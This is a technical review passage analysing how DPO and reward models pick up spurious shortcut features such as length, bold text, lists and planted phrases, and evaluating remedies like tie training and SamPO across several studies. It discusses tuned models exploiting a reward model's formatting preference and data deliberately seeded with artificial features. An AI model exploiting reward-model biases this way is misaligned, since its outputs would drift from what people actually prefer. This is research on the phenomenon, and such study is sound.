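When a training set is balanced for length, length alone doesn't predict which answer wins. But a reward model also detects many other properties of an answer, and length can still help predict the winner when combined with those. A model trained on balanced data can therefore learn a length penalty that doesn't reflect anyone's preference.

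Suppose judges care only about thoroughness. They choose the more thorough answer 80% of the time and split evenly when two answers are equally thorough. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so the longer answer wins in 590 of 1,000 pairs. An experimenter balances the set for length by randomly discarding 180 of those 590 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Original set: longer won / shorter won | Balanced set: longer won / shorter won |
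|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more thorough | 320 / 80 | 222 / 80 |
| Equally thorough | 250 / 250 | 174 / 250 |
| Shorter answer is more thorough | 20 / 80 | 14 / 80 |
| All pairs | 590 / 410 | 410 / 410 |

In the original set, a learner that can detect thoroughness gains nothing by also using length, because the longer of two equally thorough answers wins exactly half the time. In the balanced set, the longer of two such answers wins only 174 times out of 424, or 41%. The learner that best fits this set gives thoroughness the same weight as before and subtracts ln(590/410) ≈ 0.36 from the longer answer's score.

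Random subsetting multiplies the odds that the longer answer wins by 410/590 in every row, so it lowers the reward model's length bonus by the same amount, however large that bonus was. If the model can detect only length, this cancels the bonus exactly. If longer answers also tend to be better, a model that detects quality will have learned a smaller length bonus, and balancing turns it into a penalty.

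### A linear analysis of DPO

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a general account of when DPO puts weight on a shortcut feature. They assume that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the list of features and $\theta$ the change in their weights since the reference model. Only the difference between the two answers in a pair matters:

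$$\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l).$$

The gap between the implicit scores is then $\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, and DPO becomes logistic regression on feature differences. Its loss has the gradient

$$\nabla L(\theta) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big].$$

The factor in front of $\Delta\phi$ is the probability the learner gives to the wrong verdict, so the pairs it gets wrong have the most effect. Training starts with $\theta$ at zero, which makes the factor ½ for every pair. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the average difference between winner and loser. If winners are longer on average, the learner starts to favour length immediately.

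To find where the weights settle, Moya and colleagues assume that score gaps stay small and replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line ½ + z/4. The error is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top],$$

and it vanishes when

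$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average products of the feature differences. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of both factors in each product, so $\Sigma$ stays the same. $\Sigma$ therefore depends only on the answers in the dataset, while $\mu$ also depends on the verdicts.

With one core feature $c$ and one shortcut feature $s$, the solution for the shortcut weight is

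$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The denominator is positive unless the two features always change in proportion. The numerator has two terms, one for each way the shortcut can gain weight. The term with $\mu_s$ is the direct effect, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the indirect effect through a correlated core feature, which they call leakage. Leakage operates even when $\mu_s$ is zero, as balancing is meant to make it.

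Leakage here means that weight intended for core features ends up on shortcuts. When the two features are positively correlated and winners are better on the core feature, the leakage term is negative, so it penalizes the shortcut. Statisticians call this suppression. For example, if the learner's internal measure of thoroughness rises partly with mere wordiness, subtracting some length from it gives a cleaner measure, so length becomes useful even though it predicts nothing alone.

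### A worked example with two features

Take $\beta = 1$, a core mean of 1, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The formula becomes $\theta_s = 2(2\mu_s - 0.5)/1.75$. Holding $\Sigma$ fixed and lowering the average shortcut difference gives these weights:

| Average shortcut difference | Part from mean bias | Part from leakage | Shortcut weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
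| 0.5 | +1.14 | −0.57 | +0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | +0.57 | −0.57 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 | 1.14 |

Halving the average difference reduces the shortcut weight to zero, and removing the difference entirely produces a penalty as large as the original bonus. These sizes are only illustrative, because typical score gaps in this example are around 1.5, where the straight-line approximation is rough. Holding $\Sigma$ fixed is also a simplification. It represents changing some verdicts while keeping all the answers, but discarding pairs would normally change both $\Sigma$ and the core mean.

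The shortcut weight is zero when $\mu_s = (\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc})\,\mu_c$, or 0.25 here, which is the difference in length expected from the winners' higher quality alone. A decorrelated split should therefore aim for independence given quality, meaning that once you know how much better one answer is than the other, learning which is longer should not change the odds of either winning. The original set of 1,000 pairs met this standard, even though the longer answer won 59% of the time, and the balanced set did not. An experimenter can't check the standard without measuring quality separately, and the reward model was supposed to provide a good measure of quality.

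A shortcut weight does harm when the shortcut's statistics change after training. In the first row of the table, the average score gap in favour of the better answer is 1.14. If better answers were longer in training but are shorter by the same amount in use, so that $\mu_s$ goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the gap halves to 0.57, whereas it would not change if the shortcut weight were zero.

### The signs after length balancing

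After length balancing, the scores of Singhal and colleagues' reward models had a slightly negative correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but still a strongly positive one on RLCD. The first two results look like the predicted penalty. However, the analysis makes a different prediction about correlations. The shortcut row of the stationary condition reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi_s\,(\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu_s,$$

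and the left side measures how closely score gaps follow length gaps. On a balanced set the right side is zero, so scores should be uncorrelated with length on the training pairs, whatever the penalty. In the last row of the table, the weight on length is −0.57 and the correlation is exactly zero, because longer answers gain from the core feature what they lose through the penalty.

A near-zero correlation therefore can't show that length has no effect on a reward model's scores. Tuning a language model against the reward model is a better test. On Stack, and in Bu and colleagues' repetition on WebGPT, tuning against the balanced reward model made answers shorter than before, as a penalty on length would.

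RLCD fits less well, perhaps partly because Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on newly generated answers, where length and content could go together more closely than in the training pairs. If the average product of the two differences were 0.9 in the new answers instead of 0.5, the scores from the penalised model in the last row would have a correlation of +0.34 with length. But tuning against the balanced RLCD reward model still lengthened the answers, which is evidence against a penalty. The linear analysis can't settle this case, because a real network can do more than add up two fixed features and may have started with its own bias.

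### When the theorem's conclusion fails

The paper's main theorem is that DPO will "generically" put weight on the shortcut if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero. "Generically" means with exceptions that have zero volume among all possible combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The exceptions occur when the two terms in the numerator cancel, which would never happen with values picked at random.

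But preference data don't come from random values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a score that depends only on core features, the learner can represent those features, and each pair is in random order. Let $D$ be the feature difference between the first and second answer. The first answer wins with probability $\sigma(w^\top D_c)$, where $w$ is the judge's weight on the core features. If the learner sets its core weights to $w/\beta$ and its shortcut weights to zero, its predictions equal the true probabilities, so the average gradient is zero. As long as no feature is redundant, the loss has a single minimum, so with enough data this is the solution. Logistic regression ordinarily puts no weight on an extra variable when the true predictors are already in the model.

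The middle row of the worked example is such a case. With a judge's weight of 1, the small-score approximation gives $\mu = \tfrac12\Sigma\,(1,0)^\top = (1, 0.25)$. Winners have more of the shortcut on average and the two features are correlated, so both conditions in the theorem hold, but the weight on the shortcut is zero. Although this exception has zero volume, most derivations of DPO assume this model.

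The result also requires the shortcut to help predict the verdict beyond what the learner can already get from its core features. This can happen because judges respond to the shortcut themselves, because the core features measure quality imperfectly, or because the verdicts depend on the core features in a way that the learner's scores cannot express. It can also happen when training stops before the learner's weights have settled.

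Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) do not state this condition in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. According to their summary, DPO makes a model care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and no wrong verdicts. In the discussion of the post, they gave the example of responses with an "actually good" score and a correlated "looks good" score, and said that ordinary training would put weight on the second even if every verdict followed the first. But ordinary training will put no weight on the second score if the learner has access to the first and the judge follows Bradley–Terry. Perfectly reliable verdicts don't generally make the claim true either. In the small-score approximation, any verdict that depends only on core features gives a shortcut weight of zero if the average shortcut difference is proportional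 to the core difference, as it is when the features are normally distributed.

The paper contains several partial answers. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't require a Bradley–Terry judge and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out judges for whom the terms cancel. In one appendix simulation, the judge responds to the shortcut features directly. This does produce reliance, but it contradicts the paper's assumption that preferences stay the same when only shortcuts change.

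Another simulation uses a judge who looks only at core features, so it is the critical test. The shortcut weights rose above the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. The authors attribute this to score gaps becoming too large for the approximation. The same pattern would be expected if the weight is temporary, since the first steps follow $\mu$ and pick up the shortcut, and later steps unlearn it. Even a temporary weight matters in practice, because developers often train on preference pairs for a single epoch. A penalty on large weights can also leave weight on the shortcut. If it adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$, the shortcut weight in the middle row of the example becomes +0.09 instead of zero.

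A third case in the appendix compares five items, and the shortcut changes only when one particular core feature changes by the same amount. No number of these comparisons can separate the two features, and training that starts from zero splits the weight equally between them. This is a real problem for preference data, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that no feature is redundant.

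The simulations in *Selective Tie Learning*, the follow-up paper from October 2026, offer the best explanation. Moya and colleagues generate verdicts from a hidden quality that the learner never observes. The core features and the shortcuts are both noisy measurements of that quality, so a learner predicts best by using both, even though the judge never looked at the shortcuts. Real answers are probably similar, because no reward model detects correctness perfectly and a feature such as length may carry some extra evidence about it.

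The weight a model gives the feature depends on how well the model can detect quality. In the first paper's experiment with a small neural network, each core feature had noise of scale 1.0, while one shortcut had noise of 0.15 and followed quality very closely. Accuracy on test pairs with the shortcuts reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This strongly supports the claim that more data doesn't remove this kind of reliance, but the shortcut was an unusually good indicator of quality.

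### Training on ties

Independence given quality is hard to arrange for pairs of unequal quality, because the experimenter must know how often the longer answer should win. For equally good answers, the right rate is one half. Moya and colleagues use this fact in their proposed remedy, tie training. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ in shortcut features, choose the winner of each pair by a coin flip, and train with the usual DPO loss.

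Random labels on tied answers reduce a learner's existing bonus for length. Suppose the learner scores the longer of two tied answers one point higher, which implies a probability of 0.73 that it will be preferred. If the random label marks the longer answer as better, the update increases the length bonus in proportion to 0.27. If it marks the shorter one as better, the update reduces the bonus in proportion to 0.73. Averaged over the two labels, the bonus shrinks in proportion to 0.23. The average update reaches zero when the tied answers score equally, so ties don't turn a bonus into a penalty.

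In the linear analysis, ties add nothing to $\mu$, because the coin flips cancel, and nothing to the core entries of $\Sigma$, because the core features don't differ. They only enlarge the shortcut entry $\Sigma_{ss}$. Suppose 30% of the training pairs in the worked example are ties, with an average squared shortcut difference of 5. The shortcut weight falls from +0.57 to +0.17 in the first row, and from −0.57 to −0.17 in the last. The core weights, which leakage had distorted, move from 0.86 and 1.14 to 0.96 and 1.04, close to the value of 1 that a learner without access to the shortcut would reach. This correction occurs whether or not the original data were balanced.

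With several shortcuts, the proof must also assume that ties don't reduce one shortcut weight while increasing the pull on others. It is less important that tied answers have exactly equal core features. In a simulation where these features differed slightly, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the shortcuts, the shortcut weights still fell about as predicted.

Thornley and colleagues compare ties with conflict pairs. Each conflict pair reduces a shortcut weight more than a tie does, especially when the weight is already small, but conflict pairs keep pushing the weight down after it reaches zero. They also require the experimenter to know which feature to target, whereas ties can reduce the weight on a feature that nobody has identified, provided the tied answers happen to differ in it.

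In DPO, $\theta$ measures the change from the reference model, so ties push the model back towards the reference. If the reference model already wrote long answers, ties won't correct that. This problem doesn't arise for a separate reward model, because the analysis measures its weights from zero.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues used invented hotels to test ties on a language model. Each example describes a traveller's needs and two hotels, and the better hotel is the preferred choice. Quality depends on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also contain seven shortcut features, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, which correlate almost perfectly with quality in training. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs for one epoch.

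They then tested it on three sets of 2,000 pairs, in which the shortcuts followed quality as in training, had no relation to it, or ran in the opposite direction. For tie training, they added pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality until these made up 30% of the data. In each tie, one hotel chosen at random received the most attractive values for every shortcut, and the other received the least attractive.

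| Training data | Normal correlation | Suppressed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

Ties improved accuracy by 9 points when the correlation was absent and by 22.5 points when it was reversed, without lowering accuracy on ordinary test pairs. In a separate series with five runs per setting, accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half of the data. Half of that gain came from the first 10% of ties.

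The low-contrast ties work as a control for the extra data. In those pairs the shortcuts still followed quality, so two hotels of nearly equal quality also had similar shortcuts. According to the theory, such ties should do little, but they accounted for about 13 of the 22.5 points gained on reversed pairs and almost all of the gain on suppressed ones. The authors suggest that random labels on near-equal hotels act as a weak regulariser. This seems plausible, but only the remaining 10 or so points on reversed pairs clearly come from the contrast in shortcuts. Adding about 2,100 ordinary pairs instead, roughly the number of ties, would have been a useful further control.

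The model trained with high-contrast ties still relied on the shortcuts to some extent. A model that ignored them would do equally well on all three tests, but this one scored almost 10 points lower on suppressed pairs than on normal ones. It did better on reversed pairs than on suppressed ones, probably because reversed shortcuts shrink every score gap consistently, while unrelated shortcuts add noise that can change which of two hotels scores higher.

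The 74.00% for ordinary training also contains a small error. The paper reports accuracies of 74.48% when the first hotel was better and 77.81% when the second was, and the overall accuracy can't be lower than both. The true gain on suppressed pairs may be slightly smaller as a result.

### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect on it. *Selective Tie Learning* turns this observation into a method for choosing a small number of ties from a large pool. If $m$ is the model's score gap on a tie and $d$ the difference in shortcut features, the average gradient over both labels is

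$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d.$$

A tie's effect on reliance also depends on how the other weights readjust. Moya and colleagues estimate this from the curvature of the loss and rank ties by the predicted reduction in reliance. They checked the ranking in a linear model by adding each of 500 ties separately and retraining. The predicted change had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, including every tie predicted to increase reliance.

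Computing these predictions for a language model takes a lot of compute, so they also tried a simpler rule that selects the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction. This rule only requires running the model on the pool. If shortcut differences in the pool are normally distributed with the same pattern as in the ordinary pairs, the expected reduction is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which grows with the size of the gap. Under that assumption, no other rule based only on score gaps does better on average.

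The researchers tested both rankings on a new version of the hotel task, in which quality included a random component that influenced the shortcuts but did not appear in the description. The shortcuts therefore contained information about the verdict that the model could not get elsewhere. To make a tie, they took the winning hotel and replaced its seven shortcut fields with those of another hotel. With 500 ties, choosing those with the largest score gaps gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed pairs, compared with 74.6% for random ties. Choosing 300 ties by largest gap gave higher accuracy than choosing 750 at random.

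The second task used real answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. The safe response always won. The researchers inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into each response, usually more into the safe one, and created ties by removing all the diamonds from a safe response. With 500 ties, accuracy on reversed pairs was 68.4% when the ties were chosen for the largest score gaps and 59.3% when they were chosen at random.

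Accuracy on reversed pairs can be misleading, because a model that has learned to penalize the shortcut will also do well on them. The follow-up paper therefore adds a test in which shortcuts are unrelated to quality, so that either favoring or penalizing them lowers accuracy. The linear model's accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with the 100 ties that had the largest score gaps. However, adding all 500 ties slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary test pairs, from 86.0% to 84.2%, because shortcuts did help predict verdicts there.

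### From invented hotels to real answers

All these experiments rely on ties that the researchers could construct. They knew the quality of every hotel, and they could remove a diamond without changing the rest of an answer. For ordinary answers, somebody has to decide that two are equally good. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators declare a tie, or asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality and then checking the result.

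Either method is limited by the quality of the judgement behind it. Suppose annotators overrate length and call a long, weaker answer equal to a short, better one. To score the two equally, the model must give a bonus for length that offsets the difference in quality, so training on many such pairs teaches it the annotators' bias. In the discussion of their post, the authors accepted that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. It can still help if careful judges pick the ties and quicker ones supply the ordinary verdicts, because it reduces the weight on features that sway only the quick judgements.

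Ties between natural answers may also do more harm than the hotel results suggest. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added tied pairs to DPO training for translation and summarisation. Task performance got worse with the ordinary loss, which tie training also uses, but not with two modified losses that treat a tie as a possible outcome. Including ties also kept the tuned model closer to the reference model, which agrees with the linear analysis. But if the tied answers differ in ways that matter, ties can hold back wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

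## Tuning language models on subsets chosen by length or shortcut strength

An experimenter can also tune a language model directly on a chosen subset of preference pairs and test what it writes. The result is harder to interpret than a reward model's accuracy because DPO computes an answer's score token by token, so the number of tokens affects the score whatever the data.

### Subsets with only longer or only shorter winners

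In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) drew two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. They selected the pairs by length alone, so that the preferred answer is always the longer one in the long subset and the shorter one in the short subset. They tuned the same model, Tulu2-13B, on each subset and on the full dataset, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks covering school maths, following checkable instructions (IFEval), physical common sense, exam questions and common misconceptions. The table also gives results for SamPO, their modified version of the DPO loss.

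| Training pairs | DPO: average | DPO: IFEval | SamPO: average | SamPO: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.7 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 37.2 |
| Long subset | 51.0 | 37.9 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Short subset | 40.6 | 6.0 | 49.7 | 33.9 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 44.1 |

DPO on the short subset lowered the model's average score by nine points, and IFEval accounts for about two thirds of that loss. Maths scores fell by six points, but scores on the exam questions, which mostly test stored knowledge, fell by less than one.

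The long subset is shortcut-heavy and the short one consists entirely of conflict pairs, so neither is a decorrelated split. The full dataset is closer to balanced, because the subset sizes imply that the longer answer won between 44% and 56% of its pairs. It is also more than twice as large as either subset, which may explain its one-point lead over the long subset. Size can't explain the ten-point difference between the two subsets.

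### Whether the data or the loss caused the collapse

Lu and colleagues blame the way DPO computes its score. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^t\mid x,y^{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^t\mid x,y^{<t})}.$$

Here $y^{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A longer answer contributes more terms. In their account, DPO overestimates the score gap when the winner is longer, underestimates it when the winner is shorter, and so learns too little from good short answers.

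The direction of this error depends on whether tuning raises or lowers token probabilities. Suppose it raises the log-probability of each winning token by 0.03 and of each losing token by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 300-token winner scores 0.8 higher than a 100-token loser, but a 100-token winner scores the same as a 300-token loser. If tuning instead lowers the log-probability of each winning token by 0.01 and of each losing token by 0.03, the 100-token winner scores 0.8 higher than the 300-token loser, and the 300-token winner scores the same as the 100-token loser.

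The formula also suggests why training on the short subset harmed the model so much. A model can fit that subset, whatever the answers contain, by making every token in them less likely. If each token's log-probability falls by 0.1 and the rejected answer is 100 tokens longer, the score gap is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, which gives a predicted preference of 73%. But probabilities at each position must sum to one, so making ordinary text less likely makes something else more likely, and the model's writing should deteriorate. A model can fit the long subset by making every token more likely, which resembles ordinary training on reasonable text. The benchmark scores can't confirm this mechanism, but it would explain why only one of two equally lopsided subsets caused a collapse.

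SamPO prevents this by randomly sampling as many tokens from the longer answer in each pair as the shorter one contains. Both sums then have the same number of terms, so a uniform shift in token probabilities cancels out. Switching to SamPO with the same short subset and starting model raised the average from 40.6 to 49.7 and shrank the difference between the two subsets from 10.4 points to 1.0. DPO did not collapse on the full dataset and SamPO did not collapse on the short subset, so the collapse required both the one-sided data and DPO's sum over all tokens.

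Even with SamPO, the model gained nothing on average from the short subset, and its IFEval score fell by three points. Sampling also means fewer tokens contribute to each update, so smaller updates may explain part of the recovery. Running ordinary DPO on the short subset at a lower learning rate would test this.

If the verdicts themselves favour longer answers, correcting the token sum should not stop the model from learning that preference. Answer lengths are consistent with this. On the full UltraFeedback data, ordinary DPO lengthened Tulu's answers from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO still lengthened them to 339. With a smaller model, SamPO gave much shorter dialogue replies than DPO (113 tokens against 250) but longer summaries (70 against 54).

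*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) later tested SamPO on MultiPref, a dataset with verdicts from 227 human annotators who tended to favour longer answers. A model with half a billion parameters wrote 289 tokens on average before preference tuning, 385 after DPO and 421 after SamPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 310, 378 and 383. The smaller model's implicit scores did change somewhat in the intended direction. After DPO, they predicted verdicts 13 percentage points better on pairs with a large length difference than on other pairs, compared with 9 points after SamPO. The token sum can evidently ruin a model trained on one-sided data, but it is not the main reason these models wrote longer answers.

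### Shortcuts in 10% or 90% of the examples

The long and short subsets cover only the two extremes. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared training sets that had the same artifact in either 10% or 90% of examples. They tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised tuning, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Supervised tuning imitates the preferred answers and never uses the rejected ones. KTO, unlike DPO, learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

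The researchers built two kinds of artifact. In "feature ambiguity", which is a shortcut feature in the usual sense, every correct answer in the affected share contains an irrelevant extra, such as a date, that the rejected answers lack. In "distributional narrowness", the correct answers come from a small part of the real range. For example, all the maths problems have answers between 1 and 5, or the correct reply to every question about a document is "no answer". The researchers then tested accuracy on a wider range of problems. The table gives average accuracy over the three models, in percent, at the 10% and 90% levels.

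| Task and artifact | Supervised tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, common words in the answer | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 only | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, keyword in the answer | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents, date in the answer | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
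| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On two further instruction tasks, most scores were close to zero at both levels, so they couldn't show a decline.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in maths but can be more vulnerable to surface cues in document questions. The table supports the claim about maths better than the claim about documents. DPO and KTO scored lower than supervised tuning on most document tasks, but they already did so at the 10% level. When the artifact became more common, supervised tuning lost 36 points on the "no answer" task and 12 on the late-passage task, while DPO lost 2.5 and 0.4. By this measure, DPO was the most robust method on both tasks.

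DPO may have been robust simply because it changed the models less. The supervised runs made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas the DPO runs made one pass at 0.000003. At the 10% level, DPO's accuracy on the four document tasks was between 30.5% and 31.1% even though the training sets contained different artifacts, as one would expect if tuning had hardly changed the models. Comparing the methods after equal movement from the starting model would be a fairer test of how they respond to the artifact.

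The flat results for feature ambiguity don't show that the models didn't learn to rely on the planted words either. In maths, these words were "the", "number" and "in". A model could learn to favour answers containing them and still solve every problem, because they don't make an answer wrong. Detecting such reliance would require counting how often the planted feature appears in new answers, or comparing scores for answers with and without it. The study also trained only one model per combination of base model, dataset, method and level, 162 in total, so differences of a few points may be chance.

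### How often a shortcut appears and how reliable it is

The "strength" of a shortcut combines two quantities. One is the share of pairs in which only one answer has the feature, $f$. The other is the share of those pairs that the answer with the feature wins, $p$. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* measures a feature by the accuracy of a rule that picks the answer with the feature and guesses when both or neither have it. In terms of $f$ and $p$, that accuracy is

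$$\tfrac12 + f\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

A feature that appears in 10% of pairs and always marks the winner gives 55%. So does a feature that appears in every pair and marks the winner 55% of the time. A learner should respond to these two cases very differently. In the linear analysis of DPO, the average feature difference is $\mu_s = f(2p-1)$ and the average squared difference is $\Sigma_{ss} = f$. Without leakage from core features, the shortcut weight settles at

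$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s}{\Sigma_{ss}} = \frac{2}{\beta}(2p-1).$$

The frequency $f$ cancels out, so it doesn't affect the final weight. It does affect how quickly the model learns the shortcut, because the first training step is proportional to $\mu_s$.

This offers another explanation for the flat results of Shuieh and colleagues. Whether they planted a feature in 10% or 90% of pairs, it always marked the correct answer there. They therefore varied how often the feature appeared but not how reliably it predicted the correct answer, unless the remaining pairs contained it by chance.

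Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, varied the two separately. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and chose the winning answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs. They trained an ordinary reward model on each version, then tested it on clean pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the losing answer. The table shows how many points accuracy rose or fell when the losing answer had the phrase.

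| Share of training pairs with the phrase | Winner had it in 30% | Winner had it in 50% | Winner had it in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

In the middle column, where the split is balanced for the phrase, accuracy barely changed even when the phrase appeared in 80% of the training pairs. When the phrase usually marked the loser, the reward model learned to penalise it, so adding it to losing answers made the test easier. Reliability determined the direction of the effect, as the linear analysis predicts. The effects were largest at a frequency of 80% but did not increase steadily from 20% to 40%.

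A single balanced split would have given only one of these columns. It would show whether reliance disappears when the feature becomes uninformative, but not how much reliance a small remaining correlation would cause. A series of splits with different shortcut strengths can measure that, which matters because nobody can balance a real dataset perfectly. Like a shortcut-heavy set, the series also tests whether the readout can detect reliance at all.

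### Bold text in under 1% of pairs

If reliability matters more than frequency, a rare feature that always marks the winner should be able to cause a strong bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in quality, removed those containing the format under study, and added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They trained a Llama-based reward model on each mixture and measured how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of this kind.

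| Share of format-biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | — | 79.5% |

At the 0.70% level, the rule "pick the bold answer, otherwise guess" would be right on only 50.35% of the training pairs, so an audit of the whole dataset could easily miss the feature. But the bold answer won in every pair that provided any evidence about bold text, and the reward model preferred the bold answer in 88% of test pairs.

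Preference for lists jumped with the smallest dose and then flattened, while preference for bold rose slowly before a large increase at 0.70%. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points near 50%, so the first step for bold may be noise. The win rate is also weak evidence of how large the bonus is. When two answers have identical content, even a tiny bonus can decide which one scores higher, so the reward model might still score a good plain answer higher than a weak formatted one.

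Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to label answers from Llama-3-8B, and tuned that model by DPO on the results. The model already used bold text and lists often, and tuning made it use both more with all four reward models, including the one trained without added formatting pairs. In a second experiment, they started from a version that used this formatting less, and alternated between generating answers and tuning on them. After the first round, with 20,000 pairs, the model was about as biased as one tuned on 60,000 pairs at once, so more data of the same kind added little. Later rounds made the bias stronger, because repeated optimisation gave the model new opportunities to exploit the reward model's preference.

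Deleting the pairs with formatted answers brought the preference for bold down to 49.0% and the preference for lists down to 52.5%. It also removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by between 4 and 8 points in all four categories. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset, which is plausible, but they did not test this with a random subset of the same size.

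### How a moderate preference becomes a habit

A shortcut can affect a language model's output even more strongly than a reward model's choices. Ferrara and colleagues planted a preference in UltraFeedback by ending each answer with a signature. Each first name was recognisably a woman's or a man's, and was more common among either Black or white Americans. Sixty simulated annotators favoured women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average, equivalent to choosing the answer signed by a woman 73% of the time when the answers were otherwise equal. DPO raised the smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96.

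DPO's formula explains this amplification. Ferrara and colleagues point out that a bonus of $c$ in the implicit reward multiplies the model's odds of producing the feature by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.33 turns even odds into 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. A reward model with the same bonus would give the answer with the feature only a 58% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal answer. A bias that looks small in pairwise predictions can therefore dominate what a tuned model writes.

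The annotators disagreed about the racial association of the names. One group of 20 tended to have the opposite preference, so names more common among Black Americans were preferred in about 67% of the pairs that differed only in the name. Yet DPO raised the probability of those names from 0.52 to 0.99. With probabilities this close to 1, the output rate no longer shows which preference was stronger in the training data.

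Features that annotators favour equally can also affect a model's output very differently. In MultiPref, annotators favoured longer answers and formatted answers almost equally, at 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, but raised its rate of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between runs. Even so, the implicit scores had picked up formatting, since they predicted verdicts 6.6 percentage points better on pairs that differed in formatting than on other pairs.

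## Preferences that follow the system that wrote the answer

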